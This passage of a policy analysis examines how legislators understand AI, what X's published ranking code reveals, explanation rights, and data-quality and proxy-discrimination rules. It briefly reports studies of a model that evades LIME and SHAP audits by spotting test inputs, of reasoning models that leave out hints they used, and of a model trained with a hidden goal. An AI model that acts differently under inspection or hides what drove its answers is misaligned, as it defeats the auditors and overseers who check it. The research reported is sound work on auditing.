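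Złotowski may have meant something narrower by "objective", such as data free of past unfairness. He also suggested that setting aside an AI system's decisions because they favour certain groups could amount to "manipulating the technology" to suit a political view. This is partly a disagreement about values, since people can agree on how a model reached its results and still disagree about whether unequal results are discrimination.

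Adriana Maldonado López expressed confidence that AI systems could regulate themselves and correct their own biases, according to Chiappetta, who paraphrases the remark without quoting it. She could have meant that developers can use software to look for bias in other software, which is true. If she meant that a biased system will improve by itself while people use it, she was mistaken. When a system's weights are fixed, its bias will ordinarily remain until someone measures it and changes the system. A legislator who expected self-correction would see little reason to require testing.

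Three other MEPs described the problem well, though quoting only them would overstate how well the committee understood bias. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques pointed out that unrepresentative data can cause bias, but that even representative data can reflect racism and sexism in society, which largely answers Złotowski. Pilar del Castillo Vera said that even a rigorously tested system may produce biased results in real-world use. Elena Kountoura said that the opacity of some systems makes bias hard to detect.

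Chiappetta concludes that MEPs' comprehension of AI is limited and that some of them consider AI sentient. There is little evidence for the second conclusion. The main quotation comes from Gilles Lebreton, who asked whether AI had evolved so far that it could create "its own selection criteria", making "bias of artificial origin" possible, but said nothing about consciousness. A model does acquire criteria in training that no programmer wrote, so his question is closer to the truth than the belief that software only follows instructions. Chiappetta's own literature review, by contrast, describes AI systems as sets of instructions that let people do things like open doors with swipe cards, which fits ordinary code much better than a trained model.

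The study has no count of how many of the 24 MEPs held each belief, so it can't show whether Złotowski's or Leitão-Marques's view was more typical. It does describe how the Parliament, in its 2023 position on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, brought the definition of an AI system into line with that of the OECD, the source Krafft and colleagues had recommended. So whatever individual members believed, the Parliament ended up close to a definition based on what systems do.

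### Six hearings in the US Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared. The first two are that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests, and that heavy regulation would put these at risk. Leach quotes the examples below, among others.

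| Belief | A witness | A senator |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous benefits | Sam Altman of OpenAI, hearing 1: the company hopes its tools will one day help cure cancer, but current systems can't | Richard Blumenthal, hearing 2: there are "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer |
| Inevitability | William Dally of Nvidia, hearing 3: the "genie is already out of the bottle" | Cory Booker, hearing 1: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" |
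| AI nationalism | Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, hearing 5: the US should avoid China's approach to regulation | Chris Coons, hearing 1: Chinese AI reinforces Communist Party values, so the US should promote AI that strengthens open societies |

Leach observes that senators often repeated witnesses' claims but left out the caveats. Altman had said plainly that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change. At the next hearing Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed both as uses of AI alongside screening X-rays, which doctors could already do with it. Someone who heard only Blumenthal would have trouble telling which of these uses already existed.

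It is less clear how often this happened. Leach also cites Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, but Durbin qualified his claims, speaking of the "potential" of AI and saying that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments. A senator speaking without notes may also drop a "one day" for brevity while still remembering the qualification.

Leach argues that the industry witnesses put these beliefs forward and the senators took them up. The order of the quotations fits this for the belief about AI's benefits but not for the other two, since Booker mentioned the genie two hearings before Dally did, and Coons raised Chinese values four hearings before Gupta. Leach does find an unspoken assumption of inevitability in Altman's testimony at the first hearing, and companies have plenty of chances to talk to senators in private. But ideas like these were also in the newspapers, and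 the transcripts can't show who persuaded whom.

The case for industry influence also depends on which witnesses count as industry. Leach says that 21 people testified, but elsewhere says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. The paper's appendix lists 21 people and labels eight of them only "Tech Industry". Five more have a present or past connection with the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. The industry's share was 38% if only its current full-time representatives count, and 62% if everyone with a connection does. Neither figure really supports Leach's claim that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell, and applied only if human-level AI is built.

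Unlike the beliefs in the European hearings, these three are not about how a model learns or why it produces a given output. A senator could hold or reject all three regardless of how well they understood training. The beliefs still affect oversight, because someone who thinks nobody can slow a technology down is unlikely to write a rule to slow it down. When some experts called for a pause in AI development, Blumenthal said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. He was mostly predicting what companies would do, and the prediction was likely to be right.

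Leach puts "mis" in brackets in the paper's title, and it isn't always obvious which understandings are mistaken. Leach dismisses the promised benefits as hype that the technology will never live up to. That is also a forecast, and progress since 2024 has made it much harder to defend. Leach also says that AI models copy rather than learn, which many specialists would dispute.

### Why hearing questions are weak evidence

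Legislators ask questions in hearings for many reasons besides wanting the answer. Chiappetta acknowledges that party affiliation shapes the topics, tone and framing of MEPs' questions, and calls this a significant limitation. Złotowski's question about discrimination may reflect his party's attitude to equality policy more than his understanding of data.

A legislator may also know the answer already and want a witness to give it for the record. In the hearing on bias, Pernando Barrena Arza described how Austria used algorithms to score people's employment prospects and how the Netherlands used them to flag people, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods, as likely to have committed benefit fraud and to penalise them. He then asked how to ensure that public services' algorithms were not biased. He probably asked this less to learn the answer than to get the two cases into the committee's final report.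 Conversely, a legislator who doesn't understand the subject may ask a polished question that an aide wrote.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a 2019 Idaho bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, which courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the tools could introduce racial bias. Opponents replied that this problem was theoretical or didn't exist. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, then turned to transparency and told the committee that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature removed the requirement to show that tools were free from bias and passed the rest of the bill unanimously.

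Judging by the whole debate, Chaney seems to have stressed opacity because it was the argument that could win, although his closing remarks alone might suggest that he saw it as the main danger of algorithms. The trade association for bail insurers, whose members lose business when courts release people without bail, had also helped to draft the bill. This evidence doesn't show whether Chaney thought that reading a tool's documents would explain its behaviour or only that publishing them was better than nothing.

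It is now harder to be sure that a person wrote the questions asked at hearings. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that congressional offices use AI to prepare them. In one case an aide to Representative Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of a defence bill. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. The European hearings took place before the release of ChatGPT, so this use of AI can't have affected Chiappetta's transcripts. It could have affected some of Leach's, and anyone who analyses hearings from 2026 will have to take it into account.

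Hearings are better evidence of what politicians are willing to say in public than of what they believe. If a committee member says that AI corrects its own biases and no colleague objects, the idea may influence the committee's work whether or not the speaker believes it.

### How well informed officials feel

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents usually answer in private, without colleagues to impress. In May 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 UK MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% felt that they understood AI's implications for citizens and society. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, reports that 6% believed existing regulators, which the government had made responsible for AI, had the necessary skills and expertise, while 69% had no confidence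 in them.

The 23% is the share of MPs who felt they understood AI's implications, not the share who understand AI. An MP may know how developers train a model without knowing how AI will affect employment. The illusion of explanatory depth suggests that some of the 23% were overconfident, but some MPs who said no may have been modest, or have known enough to see how uncertain the consequences were. The 2024 general election also replaced many of these MPs.

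MPs in the same survey also said how comfortable they were with particular uses of AI. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, but only 30% with AI making decisions about harmful content. The software for both jobs can be very similar, since each sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The difference need not reflect confusion, because the MPs may have been judging how serious a mistake would be, and a wrongly deleted post may worry them more than a wrongly filtered advertisement.

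Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Across the two years, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

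Meanwhile, the officials' support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Officials can reasonably want regulation without feeling able to write it themselves, but many of them would then depend on someone else to explain what a rule would do. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys find out where officials feel least informed, for instance about the technical side of AI, which their own survey did not separate from other kinds of knowledge.

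The evidence on state legislators is thinner. As a follow-up to an earlier field experiment on legislative offices, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) completed it. The respondents resembled state legislators in general on most measures, though a larger share were Republicans. Offices that answer an email about AI policy are probably also more interested in AI than those that don't.

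In this group, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and 65% wanted to start regulating at once instead of waiting to learn more. The only question about knowledge was how much respondents had heard about AI before that day, from "nothing at all" to "a lot". By then they had been given a definition of AI as computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that "usually require human intelligence". This definition came from academics who study AI policy, and it counts as human-like under Krafft and colleagues' scheme.

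Technical training doesn't guarantee broad knowledge of AI policy either. For *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Americans with science or engineering degrees who worked on AI policy. Before October 2023, they asked each one about current efforts to make AI ethical. Nine could name or clearly describe a specific policy document or proposal. Together they came up with 21, but ten of those came from one person, and only four people mentioned the EU's AI Act.

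This measures knowledge of policy, so it can't show whether the 15 understood machine learning. It does suggest that expertise is more uneven than job titles imply. An engineer may understand a model without knowing which rules apply to it, and a legislator may have the opposite gap. One interviewee said that "when Washington doesn't fully understand something, their answer is to ban it". The interview study contains no evidence for this, and the Idaho legislature, for example, responded to a "black box" by demanding documents.

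More recent surveys have mostly asked about other things, such as who should regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides in one poll wanted a combination of federal and state rules. Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff before designing a training course and found uneven knowledge and large gaps in awareness of AI governance, according to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments. If most people reply, surveying everyone avoids the problem of self-selected respondents, but few other parliaments seem to have tried it.

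### No direct test of legislators

No published study seems to have tested legislators' knowledge of how AI systems work. The surveys of MPs, local officials and state legislators record opinions and self-assessments, which can't be checked against how the systems work.

Researchers do test the public's knowledge of AI, though some of the tests are easy to pass without understanding much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classed people as having high knowledge of AI if they correctly answered three factual questions, to which the answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. Someone who follows the news could get all three right and still believe that programmers write a chatbot's replies in advance.

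Asking legislators the Searchlight Institute's question about what a chatbot does when it answers would be more useful, and would take each of them less than a minute. Asking them for predictions would be better still, because their answers would show whether a mistaken belief matters for a rule. Researchers could ask what would happen to a feed if the company published its code, or to a hiring model if the company deleted the column for sex, and compare the answers with what happens when someone tries it.

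Recruiting legislators for the test would be the hard part. Few politicians would welcome a published score, even an anonymous one for their whole chamber. Their staff might also answer for them. Jacobson and colleagues invited either the legislator or an aide to fill in the questionnaire, so a test sent the same way could end up measuring an aide's knowledge instead of the legislator's. That might still be useful if the same aide will later draft amendments.

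## Rules that treat a model as a program that can be read

Such a test could check the belief that someone wrote an AI system's behaviour into its code, so that a company can reveal it by publishing the code or stating the reason for a decision. This belief is correct for plenty of government software. A program that calculates child benefit applies rules that a programmer wrote, and anyone who can read them can work out what a family will get. The belief is wrong for a trained model, which gets most of its behaviour from data.

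### One post on its way through X's code

X is the best case for studying what outsiders can learn from published code, because no other large social network has released as much. It published a large part of its recommendation code in March 2023 and made substantial updates in July 2023 and September 2025. It released a rewritten version in January 2026, and in August it added the coefficients that its live feed was using.

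Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the September 2025 version of X's published code, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back towards its source as far as the published code allowed. In one of their examples, a user with a paid blue checkmark posts a reply, and the system scores it for a viewer who doesn't follow that user.

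| Step | What the code shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting candidates | About 35 sources can supply posts by people the viewer doesn't follow | Which sources are on, and how many posts each supplies |
| First filters | The software drops posts older than 48 hours | Nothing, for the age limit |
| Looking up information | The software fetches the author's checkmark status, a similarity score and, if X has turned them on, labels from its language model, Grok | The services that produce all three |
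| Scoring | A model predicts 15 kinds of reaction, and the software adds them up using coefficients | The model and the live coefficients |
| Adjusting | The software multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply | Whether X uses these values on the live feed |
| Last filters | The software can remove posts that Grok has labelled as spam, gore, violent or adult | How Grok decides, and whether the filters are on |

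All 30 coefficients in the published version are set to zero, and the live system replaces them with other values. Taken literally, the published values would give every post on X a score of zero. A reader can predict little with confidence except that a reply will drop out of the ranking once it is more than two days old.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code in use depends on something X left out. Publishing more code wouldn't fill all these gaps, because some of the missing pieces are trained models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

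Looking in the code for one suspected behaviour can also mislead. In 2023 the software multiplied the scores of posts from users with a paid checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. No code that runs in the September 2025 version does this, but the ranking model receives the checkmark as one of its inputs and may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. Reading the code can't show whether it has, so an official who finds no multiplier can't safely conclude that paying no longer affects reach.

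The old multiplier was also easy to misread, since doubling a post's score doesn't double its audience. Suppose the last post a viewer sees before closing the app scores 0.25. The viewer would still miss a post whose score doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, but would now see one whose score doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Narayanan notes that only Twitter could know the effect on reach, and only if it had run an experiment.

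Published code can also include parts that no longer run. X left three pipelines from 2023 in the 2025 release, including filters against posts from competitors' accounts. A reader who didn't check which parts still ran could have reported these filters as current policy.

### What changed in 2026

There was less to read in the January 2026 release. According to LexisNexis, X's sister company xAI announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system. A model now does most of what those features and rules did.

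The August release answered much of the earlier criticism. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. A user who has the ranker, the coefficients and their own account history can get much closer to working out why a post reached them. To predict someone else's feed, they would still need that person's history, which X can't publish without violating that person's privacy.

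The settings also keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary by Mick, who follows each release, lists four changes since August to the coefficient for "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72. An auditor who used the August figure in December would get some rankings wrong. Mick could track the changes only because X kept publishing them, which it mostly failed to do between 2023 and 2025. Even so, the public code lacked a switch for a new penalty on posts that fish for replies, so Mick had to guess whether the penalty was active.

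Nobody outside X can yet confirm that the code it published is the code it runs. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### What outsiders learned from the releases

Outsiders still learned a good deal. Narayanan considered the scoring formula the most important disclosure in 2023. Twitter kept it outside the code and had to publish it separately. The formula appeared to ignore how long people paused on a post. It also gave a lot of weight to negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want, which required no knowledge of programming.

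In the NYU CSMaP article, the political scientist Sol Messing described code that measured how changes to the feed affected Musk's experience of the site, and other code that did the same for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter deleted some of this code soon after people noticed it. Messing also refuted a report that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine. The label behind the report belonged to Spaces, an audio product, and had no effect on ordinary posts in the feed.

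Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 version, Grok can label each post's politics as left, right or neutral. A programmer wrote in a comment that the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the released code contradicts this. But the software can also log how many posts of each kind a user has seen. Whether X does so, and how it uses any logs, depends on settings and services outside the release.

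Some researchers have used the published design to run experiments that X would be unlikely to allow on its live feed. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 ranker and calibrated a simulation of it with posts about the 2024 US election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies were 33% of the engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites. The formula adds everything up, so enough predicted likes and retweets can compensate for a lack of predicted replies.

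In Li and Gao's simulation, changing the coefficients did little to close the gap in exposure between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it, so a regulator who ordered a higher coefficient for replies might not have fixed the problem. Holding back posts until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce the gap, though X's real users might react differently from simulated ones. Without the published formula, Li and Gao would have had little basis for testing a change to the coefficients.

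Code can also help rule out crude explanations, such as the common suspicion that Musk had programmers write a right-wing bias into the feed. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that he had no need to, because the model has learned that anger attracts replies and keeps people on the platform. The argument is plausible, but the code can't prove it, since any such learning happened in training. It gets some support from an earlier study of Twitter's feed in 2016, which found that the ranking favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company.

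### Demanding the reason for a decision

Instead of examining the code, officials can require the company to explain how it reached a decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people who are subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that disclosing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

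The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain high-risk decisions and of the AI system's role in them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state the main parameters they use to rank feeds in plain language, and it lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain how their recommender systems work.

These laws are more sophisticated than the belief that reading the code is enough, which the court rejected outright. But they still assume the company can find out why its system did what it did. With a trained model, the company usually has to construct an explanation after the fact.

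To give reasons for refusing a loan, a bank can use a common method called LIME. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the application, changing details such as income or postcode, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The bank reports the largest terms in the formula as the reasons for the refusal. These reasons describe the formula, which may not behave like the model.

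Another popular method, SHAP, divides responsibility for the result among the applicant's details. A model might refuse people only if they earn less than €2,000 a month and have lived at their address for less than two years. An applicant earns €1,900 and moved in a year ago. SHAP can start from a typical applicant who passes both tests and swap in this person's details one at a time, in every possible order. If income goes in first, the decision doesn't change until the address is swapped in, so SHAP attributes the refusal to the address. In the other order, it attributes the refusal to income. Averaging the two orders assigns half the responsibility to each.

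The arithmetic is correct, but the applicant could easily conclude that a higher income would solve only half the problem, when another €100 a month would get the loan approved. Explaining how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, would have prevented this mistake.

The altered copies also cause trouble because some describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building a model that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial one. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule.

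Asking a language model for its reasons has a different weakness, because the model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time.

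### Whether explanations help the people who check models

Even specialists misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a model designed to be easy to interpret, then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as badly filled-in missing values, to see whether the tools would help participants notice them. Participants often trusted the tools too much. Some saw a suspicious pattern in a chart and made up a plausible reason for it. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. The participants built models for a living, so an official who receives the same chart in a company's report is unlikely to do better.

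In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested whether explanations reveal a flaw to users who, like most auditors, aren't already looking for it. They trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals such as a blurred background. The three types of explanation they tried were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for. Some also pointed to irrelevant signals in models that didn't use them.

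Deeper access has given better results. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The sample is small, and the result can't show how much the tools for looking inside the model helped, because the successful teams could also search the data.

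Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, objects that explanation rules can hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may also give a respectable reason for refusing a loan when the real cause was something else, and nobody can inspect the officer's brain. This is a good argument against demanding perfect explanations, but it is less persuasive as a case for accepting poor ones, because a bank can rerun its model with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, which it can't do with the officer.

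### Laws that offer a feed without personal ranking

Some lawmakers have tried to let people avoid personalized ranking instead of requiring platforms to explain it. The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. This could be a chronological feed or, it seems, a list of the most popular posts in the country. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before platforms can show minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using data about the user. In the US Congress, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, first introduced in 2019, would require large platforms to let everyone switch to a feed that doesn't use such data.

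These laws will work as intended if personalized ranking causes the harm and turning it off undoes the harm. Researchers have tested this mainly for political attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) describes an experiment that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved randomly chosen volunteers to chronological feeds on Facebook or Instagram for three months. The analysis covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, including those who kept the normal feed.

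People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not change detectably. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation in the normal feed. The results might have been different in an ordinary year.

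For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off, which the Meta study hadn't done.

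| Outcome | Switching ranking on (1,206 people) | Switching ranking off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The table compares each group with similar people who stayed on their original feed. Only the four effects of switching on are statistically significant. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other side. The figures for accounts come from the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

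Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The ranking showed users conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the ranking was gone. The researchers can't rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed were different to begin with and reacted differently to the same posts.

Both experiments found that turning ranking off had no detectable effect on attitudes, so their results are closer than their headlines suggest. But Meta's ranking reduced the amount of political content in the feed, while X's increased it from 46.5% to 50.2% of posts. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in X's chronological feeds and 11.3% in its ranked ones. A law requiring a chronological option could therefore give users more politics on Meta's platforms and less on X.

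This evidence suggests that laws letting existing users switch off ranking would do little to change political attitudes. Laws that decide what a new account sees from the start could do more, because they would apply before ranking had influenced whom the user follows. The state laws for minors partly do this, but they aim to reduce compulsive use, and neither experiment studied children. The drop in time spent on Facebook and Instagram gives some support to the laws' premise. On X, the fall in engagement after users switched off ranking was too small to distinguish from chance.

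The kind of posts a ranking favours may matter more than whether the feed is ranked at all. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. This did change how people felt about the other party. Both versions of the feed still used personal ranking, so a law concerned only with profiling would have treated them alike.

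### Asking for the right things

A disclosure rule is more useful if it starts from the question an official wants answered. Bekavac and Mayer would have X score matched posts with the checkmark on and off to find out whether paying for it increases reach. An official who wants to know what kinds of engagement the company rewards needs the live coefficients, with dates. Narayanan says companies can release this kind of information without their code. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) proposes describing platforms by what their feeds optimise for.

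Auditors checking posts that Grok has labelled as spam need the instructions given to Grok, its error rates and the labels it assigned. They need the original labels because running Grok again on the same post could produce a different one. Bekavac and Mayer also want companies to mark which parts of a release are in use, so that nobody mistakes unused parts for policy.

Companies have good reasons to resist some disclosure. Spammers who knew a filter's exact threshold could evade it more easily, and models can contain information about users. The DSA partly addresses this by letting regulators and approved researchers request data that the public can't see. It doesn't mention source code by name, but it doesn't seem to exclude it either.

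Users often have a narrower question, such as whether the platform is hiding their posts. Social Media Today reports that in August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts over the past month. If the list is complete, it answers their question more directly than code would.

Code is most useful alongside measurements of what the feed does. Twitter's researchers found that its ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries. That result doesn't identify the cause. An auditor with the code, the live settings and the model could test whether the skew came from the choice of candidate posts, the coefficients or something the model had learned, and a regulator would then know which to order the company to change.

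## Rules that locate a model's behaviour in its data

If a skew in X's feed came from something the model had learned, the regulator would want to know about the data it learned from. Many rules on AI concern training data. They are better targeted than rules about code, but officials can still expect too much of them. Clean data doesn't guarantee a fair model. A model can disadvantage an ethnic group without receiving anyone's ethnicity as an input. Deleting a person's record doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

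### How error-free data left the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed that companies train and test high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this rule would have put a company in breach for one mistyped date of birth.

By August, DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, was calling this almost impossible to achieve. It pointed out that there was no agreed method for showing that data was complete, and that data can be representative for one use but not another.

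*Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) collects written comments from 17 governments, at least nine of which objected to the wording. Slovakia called the requirements unrealistic. Czechia and Belgium preferred to ask for "reliable" data, and Finland for data "sufficiently" free of errors. Austria, by contrast, kept both requirements and proposed that the data should also be up to date, diverse and inclusive.

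Sweden argued that some systems need "dirty" data, such as those that detect hate speech online. People who post insults often misspell them, sometimes on purpose to get past a filter. If a developer corrected the spelling in the training data, the model could miss the insults that people actually type. A misspelled insult may not even be an error in the data, since it accurately records what someone wrote. Completeness is just as hard to define, because a surgical robot may encounter an anatomical variant so rare that no hospital in the dataset has recorded it.

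The Council of the European Union's progress report on the negotiations, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2021), described the requirement as "almost impossible to meet in most scenarios", which is close to DIGITALEUROPE's phrase. Companies may have influenced the governments, but anyone who had worked with a large dataset could have reached the same conclusion independently.

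The Council's 2022 draft added "to the best extent possible". The Parliament's 2023 draft required data that was "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The final Article 10 combines the two. It requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but companies have to avoid errors and gaps only "to the best extent possible", judged by what the system is for. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) reproduces the article for the people writing technical standards.

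There is only weak evidence that the officials who wrote the first draft believed in perfect data. According to the Czech and Danish comments, the Commission had explained that it didn't expect error-free datasets. Companies also had to examine their data for possible biases under the draft, which would have been pointless if the drafters thought that error-free data couldn't be biased. Careless wording explains the episode at least as well as a misconception does. Companies would still have had to obey the wording, though, so the governments were right to change it.

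### How accurate data can produce an unfair model

A system trained on perfect data can still be unfair, because developers also choose what it predicts. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity in scores would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

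Correcting errors in the bills would not have fixed this, because even accurate bills could be a poor measure of who was ill. An explanatory passage in the final Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, extends the quality requirements to labels, the answers that a model learns to give. But a label without errors can still measure the wrong thing. Article 10 also covers developers' assumptions about what their data measures, and a developer who took that seriously might notice that cost isn't the same as need.

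The training objective can cause unfairness too. Suppose that 90% of loan applicants belong to group X and 10% to group Y, that the training data has the same proportions, and that the developer can choose between two models.

| | Wrong decisions in group X | Wrong decisions in group Y | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| Model 2 | 7% | 9% | 7.2% |

An objective that counts every mistake equally favours model 1, although model 1 is wrong about a quarter of group Y. Making the data more representative won't help, because it already matches the applicants. The developer could favour model 2 by counting mistakes about group Y more heavily, but the bank would then make slightly more mistakes in total, and nobody can tell by inspecting the data whether to accept that.

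Finally, people can use the same predictions in different ways. A model might accurately predict which patients will miss a clinic appointment, many of whom depend on an unreliable bus. The clinic could send them a taxi, or it could book a second patient into the same slot. Double-booking would make the people who rely on the bus wait longest when they do arrive. An inspector who looked only at the training data would rate the two uses the same.

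### Why removing a protected attribute doesn't remove discrimination

Discrimination law protects attributes such as ethnicity and sex. Deleting them from the data is a natural precaution, but other variables can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about the deleted attributes.

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district 1, and everyone else lives in district 2. An employer's model doesn't know which group anyone belongs to. It selects 50% of applicants from district 1 and 10% of those from district 2, and within each district it selects the two groups at the same rate. The overall rates are

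group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

group B: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%.

The model selects members of group B less than half as often as members of group A. (The ratio of the two rates, here 0.43, is the impact ratio that New York City's hiring law makes employers publish.)

The employer might delete the district as well, but a model can combine many weak clues. If the groups are the same size, someone who knows only that an applicant lives in district 1 can guess "group A" and be right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B also went to a certain type of school, and that within each group, schooling is unrelated to district. For an applicant who lives in district 1 and went to that type of school, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the guess is right 94% of the time. Deleting the district would still leave the school, and a real application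 form may contain dozens of such clues.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it neutral to those terms, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't penalise women in other ways, and Amazon gave up the project.

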